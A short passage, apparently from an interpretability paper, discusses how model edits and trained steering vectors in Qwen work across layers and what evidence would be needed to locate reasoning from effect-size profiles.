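An edit can succeed without changing the place where the model originally stored the fact, because it only has to write a signal that later layers will use instead. The same applies to the trained vectors in Qwen, which raised accuracy from almost every depth.

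Later steering experiments give more support to choosing layers by measurement. Hundia and colleagues found that separation was usually a good guide to where steering works, but they tested behaviours such as flattery rather than single facts. To use an effect-size profile to locate where a model reasons, a researcher would also need to show that the peak predicts how much performance drops when each layer is removed, on both reasoning tasks and comparison tasks of equal length.
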